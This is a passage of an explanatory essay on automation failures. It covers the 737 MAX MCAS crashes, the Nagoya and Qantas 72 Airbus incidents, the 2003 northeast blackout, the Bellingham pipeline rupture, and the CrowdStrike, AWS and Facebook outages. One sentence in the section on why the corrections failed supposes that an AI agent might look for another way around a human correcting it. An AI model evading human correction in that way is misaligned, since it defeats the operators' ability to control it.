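The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a small part of the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. When a faulty sensor set it off, it pushed the aircraft's nose down, and it did so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. Its effect grew through this repetition, not by spreading from one machine to another as a worm does. Two aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

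### What MCAS was for

Pilots raise or lower an airliner's nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. The elevators are hinged to the horizontal stabilizer, a larger surface at the tail that sets the position the nose takes when nobody touches the column. Moving the stabilizer until the column needs no force is called trimming. On a 737, pilots trim with switches that run an electric motor, or by hand with a wheel beside their seats. If the stabilizer is far from where it should be, they have to keep pulling or pushing hard on the column.

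The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier models, and Boeing's tests showed that they would tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS was meant to counter the upward push by moving the stabilizer to lower the nose. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report, also gives a commercial reason: the MAX had to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training. MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps (wing panels extended for take-off and landing) retracted.

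The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight and did not compare it with the other. Boeing originally limited a single MCAS command to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds in March 2016. On the cockpit trim scale, zero degrees is fully nose-down, and flight 610 began its take-off at 6.6. From there, three full 2.5-degree commands without correction would have moved the stabilizer fully nose-down.

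Pilots could stop or reverse a command with their trim switches, but doing so also reset MCAS, which issued another command if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later. According to KNKT, Boeing assumed that pilots would always trim the aircraft completely back to neutral, so that each new command would start from the same safe position. If they undid only part of each command, the remainders added up. Repeating the command made sense if the angle really was too high, but with a broken sensor the reading never fell, so MCAS could never reach its stopping condition.

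Boeing also weakened an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off any electric trim that was lowering the nose. MCAS had to lower the nose while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could then stop MCAS for good only with a pair of cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the trim motor from both MCAS and the pilots' own controls. The flight manuals and training did not mention MCAS.

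### The crew that stopped it

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer said it had passed the installation test, but he recorded no values, and the photographs he offered as proof showed a different aircraft. US investigators and Boeing later repeated the test with a deliberately misaligned sensor and detected the error.

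The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. At lift-off the captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. Messages warned that the left and right instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. The captain let the copilot fly, compared the instruments and decided that his own were wrong. After the crew retracted the flaps, the nose kept dropping, and the copilot said the aircraft was "too heavy to hold back". An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat pointed out that they were diving. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, and the aircraft became controllable. When he turned the motor back on, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew trimmed by hand and landed safely after about an hour and a half.

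KNKT calls the decision to continue to Jakarta "highly unusual", since only five of the 27 recorded 737 flights since 2001 in which a stick shaker came on during or soon after take-off had continued to their destination. The captain's entry in the maintenance log listed the disagreeing instruments and a warning light but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. He also filed an electronic safety report that mentioned trim "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

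The engineer in Jakarta followed the repair instructions for disagreeing altitude readings, cleaned the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. The instructions did not call for a test of the angle-of-attack reading. An "AOA disagree" message would have led him to test it. Boeing had intended the message to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software mistake it worked only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display, and Lion Air had not bought it. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

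### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 left Jakarta at 6:20 a.m. on 29 October with 189 people on board. The stick shaker activated and the instruments disagreed, as before. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS ran for ten seconds and moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8. The captain trimmed back and called for the flaps to be extended again. This happened to disable MCAS, although nothing on the voice recording suggests that the crew knew why. About two and a half minutes later, the crew retracted the flaps again, which allowed MCAS to reactivate.

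Over the next five minutes, according to the times in KNKT's account, MCAS activated 21 times, about once every 15 seconds. The captain countered it each time by trimming the other way. MCAS ran for about 96 seconds in total and he trimmed for about 120, because with the flaps retracted, the pilots' switches moved the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. He held the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

Meanwhile, the copilot was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. The captain had asked for its first steps at 6:21:37, and the copilot began reading it at 6:25:17. They needed the runaway stabilizer checklist, which includes the cutout switches. The pilots had told air traffic control about a flight-control problem but had not declared an emergency, so controllers kept giving them headings, eight in all.

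At 6:30:48 the captain asked the copilot to take over. He did not mention that he had been trimming against something all this time.

| Time | MCAS command | Copilot's nose-up trim in reply | Trim setting after the command | Copilot's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | Not given |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds, in two parts | 2.9 | 65 pounds |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 pounds |
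| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 93 pounds |
| 6:31:53 | Until the recording ended a second later | None | | |

The copilot applied about 10 seconds of nose-up trim against 23 seconds of nose-down trim from MCAS, and tried to make up the difference by pulling back on the control column. His pull peaked at 103 pounds, above the 75-pound maximum that certification rules allow for a short two-handed pull. Flight 610 hit the Java Sea a little over nine minutes after the first MCAS command.

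### Ethiopian 302

In November 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual. If a bad angle-of-attack reading caused repeated nose-down trim, pilots were to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and keep the cutout switches in the CUTOUT position for the rest of the flight. Four months later the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

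*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, summarizes the early findings. Shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one's. When the flaps retracted, MCAS ran for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain reversed part of the command. MCAS acted again after its usual five-second delay, and he reversed all of the second command but not what remained of the first. The crew then moved the cutout switches.

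Those switches stop the stabilizer wherever it happens to be. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew were able to trim by hand afterwards. The Ethiopian crew had stopped it too far nose-down and had to keep pulling back on the control column. According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, they tried manual trim and it did not work. The usual explanation is that air pressure on a badly trimmed stabilizer at high speed makes the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim worked again for two brief moments, so someone had probably switched it back on to raise the nose. That also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

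### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer rates how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how closely it must study the causes. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS command "major", the second-lowest of four grades. According to KNKT, Boeing therefore did not carry out a fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Such an analysis might have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

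Boeing based the rating on the assumption, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would readily recognize the problem, overcome it with the ordinary controls, immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and follow memorized procedures. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, and pilots recovered even when it moved to the limit of MCAS's authority and beyond. When Boeing raised the limit in 2016, it kept the "major" rating, reasoning that high speed was the worst case and that the limit at high speed had hardly changed.

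The assumption that pilots would respond immediately was too optimistic. One case Boeing rated was a runaway equivalent to three seconds of trim, but the captain started to correct about 11 seconds after MCAS first acted on flight 610, and about 12 seconds after on flight 302. Slow reactions alone did not cause the crashes, since the simulator pilots had recovered from a full command. Boeing also expected crews to recognize continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again later. The speed trim system also moves the stabilizer automatically during a normal climb, so movement alone was not unusual. Even the captain who stopped MCAS on the way to Jakarta reported it as a fault in the speed trim system.

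The NTSB's main criticism was that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the moving stabilizer but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots had no stick shaker and no messages about disagreeing speeds and altitudes. According to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. The FAA and industry had already acknowledged in a joint study in 2002 that there was no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, and a wider reform of aircraft certification followed.

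Although three flights are a small sample, they count against Boeing's rating, which relied on trained crews routinely responding correctly. Two of the three crews found the right switches, but only after MCAS had acted at least twice.

### Design, maintenance or crew

The investigators disagreed about how much weight each cause deserved. The Indonesian report, by KNKT, lists nine contributing factors. Euronews (2019) summarizes them as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reads the report as treating Boeing as the catalyst for an accident that would not have happened without the other factors. KNKT criticizes Lion Air and the crew fairly strongly, noting that the copilot's training records already showed difficulty handling the aircraft, and that the captain and copilot each concentrated on their own task without telling the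 other what they were doing.

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named only one probable cause: repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS because of a false sensor reading (AeroInside, *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The NTSB thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. When the Ethiopian bureau left out the NTSB's comments, the agency published them itself (NTSB, 2022), and French investigators also released comments of their own. John Lauber, a former NTSB member and later a safety executive at Airbus, said in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that a "multitude of issues" about the crew's actions needed fuller study.

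Both sides had some interest in the outcome. The Ethiopian government runs the investigation bureau and owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the country where Boeing built the aircraft. But the NTSB had already criticized Boeing's assumptions in 2019, so its comments are hard to read as a defence of the company.

The design deserves the most weight if the causes are judged by which single change would have prevented both crashes. If MCAS had compared the two sensors, it would not have acted on either flight. Better maintenance would have saved flight 610 but probably not flight 302, whose sensor failed in the air. More skilful flying might have saved either, but crews would have needed that skill every time a sensor failed. The crews' actions still matter, because the next failure may be one that no designer has anticipated.

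### Nagoya and Qantas 72

Two Airbus cases show that automation can override a crew even when no sensor has failed, and that a bad sensor reading does not always lead to a crash.

On 26 April 1994, the copilot of China Airlines flight 140 was landing an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon a landing and climb. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the aircraft rose above its approach path and he pushed the column forward to get back down. Someone then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode. As the copilot pushed the nose down with the elevators, the autopilot moved the stabilizer the other way until it was near its nose-up limit. RVS's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya* says the captain noticed the mode and repeatedly told the copilot to disconnect the autopilot, but 40 seconds passed before he did. When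 the copilot stopped pushing, nothing counteracted the stabilizer. The aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

The autopilot worked as Airbus had designed it. It was carrying out a command that the copilot had given by mistake, and pushing on the column did not cancel it. FlightGlobal reports that the Japanese investigators blamed both the design of the flight-control computer and the airline's crew and training. Airbus already knew of three similar incidents and had recommended a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed against it. The aircraft had not yet received the modification, though it was due to.

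Qantas flight 72 had a false angle-of-attack reading, like the two MAX flights. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending short spikes of wrong values. Two minutes later the flight computers responded by pitching the plane down, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). The command lasted under two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but the sudden movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed.

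The A330 had the redundancy that MCAS lacked, with two healthy units beside the faulty one, but in rare circumstances a software flaw let spikes from one unit through. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the finding that this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours. The crew handled the emergency well, but they did not have to override the automation because its commands were brief and ended on their own. They also had thousands of feet of altitude to spare, whereas Flight 610 spent its last minutes at about 5,000 feet.

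### Why the corrections failed

For five minutes, the captain of Lion Air flight 610 successfully countered MCAS's repeated nose-down commands. This required a full correction every 15 seconds, and four inadequate corrections in a row were enough to lose the aircraft. MCAS only repeated the same command, whereas an AI agent might look for another way around him.

The automation's authority, meaning how far it could move the aircraft compared with the pilots, mattered at Nagoya and in both MAX crashes. In each case the automation moved the stabilizer while a pilot relied at least partly on the elevators. The elevators can hold the nose in place for a while, but they do not undo the trim. At Nagoya, the copilot's pushing on the column hid how far out of trim the aircraft was until he let go.

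The Lion Air captain's success may have hidden the danger from his copilot in the same way. The aircraft was flying roughly level while the copilot was busy with a checklist, and he took over without knowing that it needed constant trimming. The crew also had no way to know that MCAS existed, that the two sensors disagreed, or that another crew had stopped the same fault the evening before with two switches.

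The alarms added to the crews' difficulty because they pointed to different problems. A stick shaker warns of an approaching stall, which usually calls for lowering the nose, but the MAX crews needed to raise it. At one point, the marks for the lowest and highest safe speeds met on the flight 610 captain's display, so it showed no safe speed. Just before impact, an overspeed warning was sounding along with the stall warning. These conflicting signals all came from one wrong reading that many systems shared. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alerts can narrow people's attention and delay their response. It sees a parallel in the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew find the cause.

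Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than a pilot can overcome with the column. It also added MCAS to the manuals and training. These changes do less about the confusing alarms, which the NTSB wanted to address with cockpit systems that tell pilots which action to take first.

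## Grid and pipeline failures where operators lost their view

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software used by power grid operators in northern Ohio stopped working, and nothing on their screens showed it. They thought the grid was sound while it lost one major line after another. The failure ended in a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Four years earlier, the controllers of a gasoline pipeline in Washington State lost the use of their computers while the pressure in the pipe was rising.

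### What a control room shows

Power grids, pipelines and chemical plants depend on industrial control systems. Sensors measure quantities such as voltage, pressure and temperature, and small computers near the equipment, called controllers, open and close valves or switches. A central system collects the measurements, displays them in a control room that may be hundreds of kilometres away, and relays operators' commands. Nobody can watch thousands of readings at once, so the system raises an alarm when a device changes state or a measurement passes a limit. Operators therefore tend to treat the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing is wrong.

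In 2003 there was no economical way to store large amounts of electricity, so power stations had to produce it at the moment customers used it. Operators also can't choose the route electricity takes, because it divides among all the available lines. If one line disconnects, its load moves to the others at once. Industry rules therefore required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the sudden loss of any single line or power station, and to restore that margin within 30 minutes after a loss.

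### The alarm program at FirstEnergy

The fullest account of the blackout is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility that served Cleveland and Akron. Its control room received its last valid alarm at 2:14 p.m. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until its buffers overflowed. By the usual account, the manufacturer, GE, later traced the stall to a race condition, the kind of fault that caused the Tyler overdoses. Two processes wrote to the same data at the same time, which left the alarm program in an endless loop.

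At 2:41 the FirstEnergy server running the alarm program failed, and the system automatically moved everything on it, including the stalled program, to a standby server, which failed 13 minutes later. The standby did not have the fault until this transfer, whereas Ariane 5's standby unit had the same fault as the active one from the start.

Both failures triggered automatic pages to the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08. Their diagnostics showed that all the expected programs were running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. According to FirstEnergy, the computer staff first heard about the missing alarms at 3:42, from an operator.

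Most of the control system kept working. It collected correct measurements and sent them to neighbouring companies, so operators could have checked the grid screen by screen if they had known that the alarms had failed. This would have been slow, especially while both servers were down, when a screen could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. But the system did not alert operators when its alarms failed. The control room also lacked a wall map of the grid, which many other control rooms had and which might have made a lost line obvious.

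NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability council, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect a problem with the alarm program. One operator's log has an entry at 2:14 about the loss of alarms, but he may have written it later.

People outside FirstEnergy's control room had better information and tried to pass it on. AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned at 2:32 about a line the two companies shared, which had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and saw no problem. AEP called again at 3:19 with confirmation from equipment at its end of the line and got the same answer. These answers led AEP's staff to decide that their own data were a "fluke", although the fault was in FirstEnergy's alarms. Between 3:35 and 3:46, the operator of a nuclear plant called three times about voltage spikes, the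 last time to warn that the plant was close to shutting down. As late as 3:41, a FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble was probably "somebody else's problem".

MISO, which oversaw the grid's reliability across the region, might have caught the problem. But its grid-modelling software was not producing usable results, partly because nobody had entered the loss of a line in another part of Ohio. MISO could not fully identify the danger until 4:04.

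### An hour in which people could have acted

Between 3:05 and 3:42, FirstEnergy lost three of its 345,000-volt lines. Power lines expand and sag as they heat up, but none of the three was carrying more than its emergency rating. They failed because trees had grown into space beneath them that should have been kept clear. FirstEnergy cleared its trees on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. A tree-trimming crew saw the second contact but reported it on a different line, which added to the confusion.

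| Time (p.m.) | Line | Load when it disconnected, as a share of its emergency rating | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Contact with a tree |
| 3:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Contact with a tree |
| 3:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Contact with a tree, after earlier contacts from which it had recovered |
| 4:05 | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Overload that its relay treated as a short circuit |

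Each loss moved more power onto the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag further. Starting at 3:39, sixteen smaller lines around Akron and Cleveland also failed. This positive feedback was slow at first, because metal takes time to heat up and the grid settled into a new balance after each loss.

Operators can stop a spreading overload by load shedding, cutting off some customers to protect the rest. The Task Force concluded from computer models that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the affected area. Before 3:41, 500 to 1,000 megawatts would probably have been enough, but the necessary amount grew quickly as lines failed. Silverstein, an investigator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, said the cut would have left only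 "a local Ohio problem".

It is less certain that FirstEnergy could have made such a cut. It had no automatic load shedding for low voltage and could disconnect few customers remotely, so it would have had to send staff out to switch off many of the rest. Its operators had no simulator training and had never experienced a major emergency. They would also have had to black out part of a large city on a calm summer day, on their own judgement, and the Task Force thought operators needed protection from liability for doing so. Working alarms would have given them an hour from the loss of the first line, which was probably enough time. As it was, they began to understand the situation only about twenty minutes before it was too late.

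### Seven minutes in which they could not

At 4:05:57 p.m., a protective relay disconnected the Sammis–Star line, although the line had not touched anything. These relays automatically cut off a line or generator when their measurements suggest a fault. A common type divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio suggests a fault.

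These relays check several zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and acts immediately. Zone 3 reaches far beyond the end of the line, as a backup in case equipment closer to a fault does not respond. It normally waits a second or two before acting. The longer the reach, the less the ratio has to fall before the relay acts. A severe overload also lowers the ratio. If the voltage is 10% below normal and the current is 60% above it, the ratio falls by 44%, and a zone 3 relay may then disconnect a line that has no fault.

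In the next five minutes, thirteen more important lines disconnected in this way, each pushing its load onto other lines. Without these relays, the overloaded lines might have lasted 20 or 30 minutes before they sagged into something. One of them had already carried 160% to 180% of its normal load for 20 minutes. The Task Force thought the grid might have stayed stable for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and shed load. This estimate is rough because nobody can model wind and sag along every line, but it suggests that the relays took away much of the time operators would otherwise have had to respond.

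The Task Force is not quite consistent about whether automatic equipment could still have helped. It writes that neither operators nor automatic systems could have limited the cascade after 4:05:57, but elsewhere it suggests that automatic load shedding in Ohio as late as 4:09 might have reduced the overloads that spread it. In either case, no control room could have understood and corrected the problem so quickly.

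At 4:10:38, the last major routes into Detroit from the west and Cleveland from the east disconnected. The two cities drew power the long way around Lake Erie, through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700 and reversed within two seconds. Relays on the lines between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as if it were a fault. By 4:10:45, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, with too few generators running to supply its customers.

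Generators have relays too, because running at the wrong speed can break turbine blades. More than 508 generating units at 265 power stations shut down in the blackout, about 84% of them after the north-east separated. Each shutdown protected a machine but left the others with more demand to meet. The share traders' risk limits had a similar effect in the flash crash.

### What the relays saved

Disconnecting the north-east protected the rest of the eastern grid. The affected area accounted for only about 10% of the grid's demand, and the areas south and west of the break were mostly unaffected. Long lines, whose relays react more easily to a surge, disconnected first and separated the areas that lost power from the rest, without any operator deciding to do so.

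Inside the separated area, automatic load shedding cut off blocks of customers in steps to reduce demand to the available supply. It worked in some places. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept power as an electrical island. Another island, mainly in western New York, supplied about 5,700 megawatts of demand from the large hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St Lawrence, and engineers later used it to restart the grid in New York and Ontario. Most of the generators that had shut down were in good condition to reconnect.

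Automatic protection worked less well elsewhere, partly because nobody had coordinated the settings. Some generators shut down in conditions that did not threaten them, and others did so before load shedding could take effect. The Task Force says these shutdowns contributed to the blackouts in Ontario and New York. Relays generally acted as set, but owners had chosen settings to protect their own equipment, and together those settings did not protect the region. It is hard to say how much more of the grid better settings would have saved, because the owners of 40% of the generators that shut down gave no useful explanation.

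The investigators also considered whether a region could have cut itself off deliberately before the surge arrived. They advised against it because separation can cause damaging power swings and nothing that day would have triggered it in time.

### The Bellingham pipeline

The NTSB's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002) puts the rupture at about 3:28 p.m. The pipe, which belonged to the Olympic Pipe Line Company, released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek that ran through a park. About an hour and a half later, the gasoline ignited and burned along a mile and a half of the creek. The accident killed two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man.

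The pipe burst where its steel was already weak, a dormant fault like the unused code at Knight Capital. The NTSB (2002) named excavation damage and inadequate inspection among the probable causes. Olympic had put the area on a list of places to dig up and examine. According to Post Alley's *The Swiss Cheese Scenario* (2024), which draws on the investigators' report, a worker visited the site and found it too wet to dig. The company meant to return when it dried out but never exposed that section of pipe.

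On the day of the accident, by the usual account, a valve further down the line closed unexpectedly. The moving gasoline couldn't stop at once, so the closure sent a wave of high pressure back up the pipe. The controllers tried to start another pump to relieve the pressure, but the control computers had stopped responding. An employee had been working on the system's database while it was running the pipeline. Once the computers recovered, the controllers restarted the line without knowing that it had burst, and more gasoline escaped.

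The first clear information came from an Olympic employee who smelled fumes in Bellingham. According to The Pop History Dig's *Pipeline Dangers*, the employee called the control room, and the controllers then began closing valves to isolate the rupture. By about 4:34 police and firefighters were closing roads near the creek. The controllers reported a "possible release" to the emergency services at 4:57, within minutes of the fire.

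The computer failure was one of five major missteps that investigators identified, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB faults pipeline firm in deadly 1999 explosion* (2002). Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB blames fatal accident on company error* (2002) also mentions poor oversight of valve testing. An undamaged pipe would probably have survived the surge, and the damaged one might have survived if the valve had stayed open or the pump had started. But the computer failure was especially harmful because the controllers used the same system to monitor and control the pipeline. FirstEnergy's operators, by contrast, could still control their grid, and could have checked its condition if they had known they needed to.

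### How physical systems differ

Physical systems often give people more time to respond than purely digital ones, because heat, mass and distance slow the damage. Slammer infected most vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In Ohio, an hour passed between the loss of FirstEnergy's first major line and the point when the blackout could no longer be stopped, and in Bellingham the gasoline took about ninety minutes to catch fire. The extra time helps only if operators know what is happening, and it can disappear. Electricity moves at close to the speed of light, and once the generators in the north-east fell out of step, the grid broke up in seconds.

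The damage is also more local. The Bellingham fire followed one creek, and the computer failure could not have burst a pipe in another state. The blackout spread much further, but only along physical lines, and its effects weakened with distance. Texas and the western grid, which have only a few small links to the eastern one, were not affected. A worm, by contrast, can reach a vulnerable computer on another continent as easily as one in the next room. Damage in physical systems is also limited because a disconnected line can't fail again and a pipeline can spill only what is in it or what people pump into it.

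Repair can take much longer. FirstEnergy restored its alarms early the next morning by fully restarting the system, but parts of the United States had no power for four days and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week, even though relays had kept most of the equipment in working order. In Bellingham, the accident destroyed much of the life in the creek, including a recently restored salmon run, according to the EPA's *Olympic Pipeline Rupture / Fire and Release to Whatcom Creek*. The City of Bellingham's *Olympic Pipeline Incident* records that the city monitored its restoration sites there until 2016, seventeen years after the fire.

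## One faulty update applied everywhere at once

When a software company updates its customers' machines over the Internet, the machines download each update automatically, so a mistake in an update can reach all of them within minutes or hours. This requires no feedback and no copying from machine to machine, unlike a worm, which has to find each new machine to infect. Nor is the mistake confined to particular routes, as an overload on a power grid is confined to the lines.

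A faulty update applied everywhere at once causes a common-mode failure, like the one that disabled two identical units on Ariane 5, but across millions of machines. Spare machines don't help if the same update has disabled them too. Companies still have good reasons to update everything together, because missing some machines can also cause failures. Knight Capital's losses began with one server that had missed an update.

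### CrowdStrike's twenty-first input

CrowdStrike sells security software whose "sensor" monitors each customer's computer for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sends out small files, called Rapid Response Content, that specify which behaviour the sensor should look for. In 2024 it did not release these files in stages, because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks.

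CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes of 19 July 2024 to a mismatch in a feature added that February to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch because they all used a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read that input. The first four files that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, didn't require it to either.

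The July file contained a specific pattern for the 21st input. CrowdStrike's checking program approved the file because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 inputs. The next time Windows passed the sensor a message of the relevant kind, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. The code did not check the list's length, so the sensor read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

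CrowdStrike had several layers of checking, but they missed the same problems. The tests all used the wildcard, and the checking program relied on the same faulty definition as the tool engineers used to write the files. Microsoft's certification tests covered each sensor version with the files current at the time, but not with later ones.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 Universal Time and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Only Windows machines that were online in those 78 minutes and ran a recent sensor version received it. About 8.5 million crashed, an average of about 109,000 a minute, according to a Microsoft figure repeated in Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. The crashes affected airlines, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, among other organisations.

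CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was fairly quick, but this mainly protected machines that had not yet received it. The sensor starts early when a computer boots, so many affected machines crashed again before they could download a correction. By the usual account, somebody had to start each of them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted disks also required a long recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July.

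The company reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, relative to the week before the update. Those percentages probably make the recovery look faster than it was, because they include machines that never crashed. If a third of all the machines had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean about 9% of the crashed machines were still down after five days.

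### An empty address at Amazon

A fault in one place can also cause widespread damage if many systems depend on that place. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. The computers were running, but the record that gives their network addresses was empty.

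Such records belong to the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory, which turns names into numerical addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should handle DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and apply the plans to the directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a race condition between two of these copies:

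1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began to apply it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address record.
3. The faster Enactor began to delete old plans. At about the same time, the slower one reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the newer plan with its own old one. Its check was by then out of date.
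4. The faster Enactor deleted that old plan, which emptied the record.
5. Because the deleted plan was the active one, no Enactor could apply any later plan, and people had to repair the record by hand.

AWS ran three Enactors so that the failure of one would not matter, but this race could not have happened with only one Enactor. The race is a good example of Perrow's point that extra safeguards can create new ways for parts to interact.

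Engineers identified the cause in 50 minutes and restored the record in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than fourteen hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers needs DynamoDB to renew a short-term lease with each one, so the leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts expired before it could finish them, and it put them back in the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines.

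Later that morning, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, marked them as faulty, and took working equipment out of service. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic response.

The damage stayed mostly within one region, and customers who kept copies of their data elsewhere could still use those copies. But some users of an AWS data-analysis service could not log in anywhere in the world, because a defect made the service depend on Northern Virginia for log-ins.

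The failure also disabled internal tools that AWS engineers had to repair before they could make further progress. Facebook had a worse version of this problem on 4 October 2021. By the usual account, a command given during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centres, and a bug in the program meant to block such commands let it through. Facebook's DNS servers then withdrew from the Internet, as they were programmed to do when connections failed. The engineers' repair tools depended on the same network, so staff had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

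### The outages of November 2026

Three large failures in the United States within five days drew attention to such dependence again. On 12 November 2026, people around the world lost access to Microsoft's e-mail service and had trouble with related products. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blamed a defect in the servers that receive traffic for these services. A fix that Microsoft began to install in July had introduced the defect, which did no harm until three ordinary conditions coincided more than three months later: some servers were out of use, Microsoft Teams had moved its traffic to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak.

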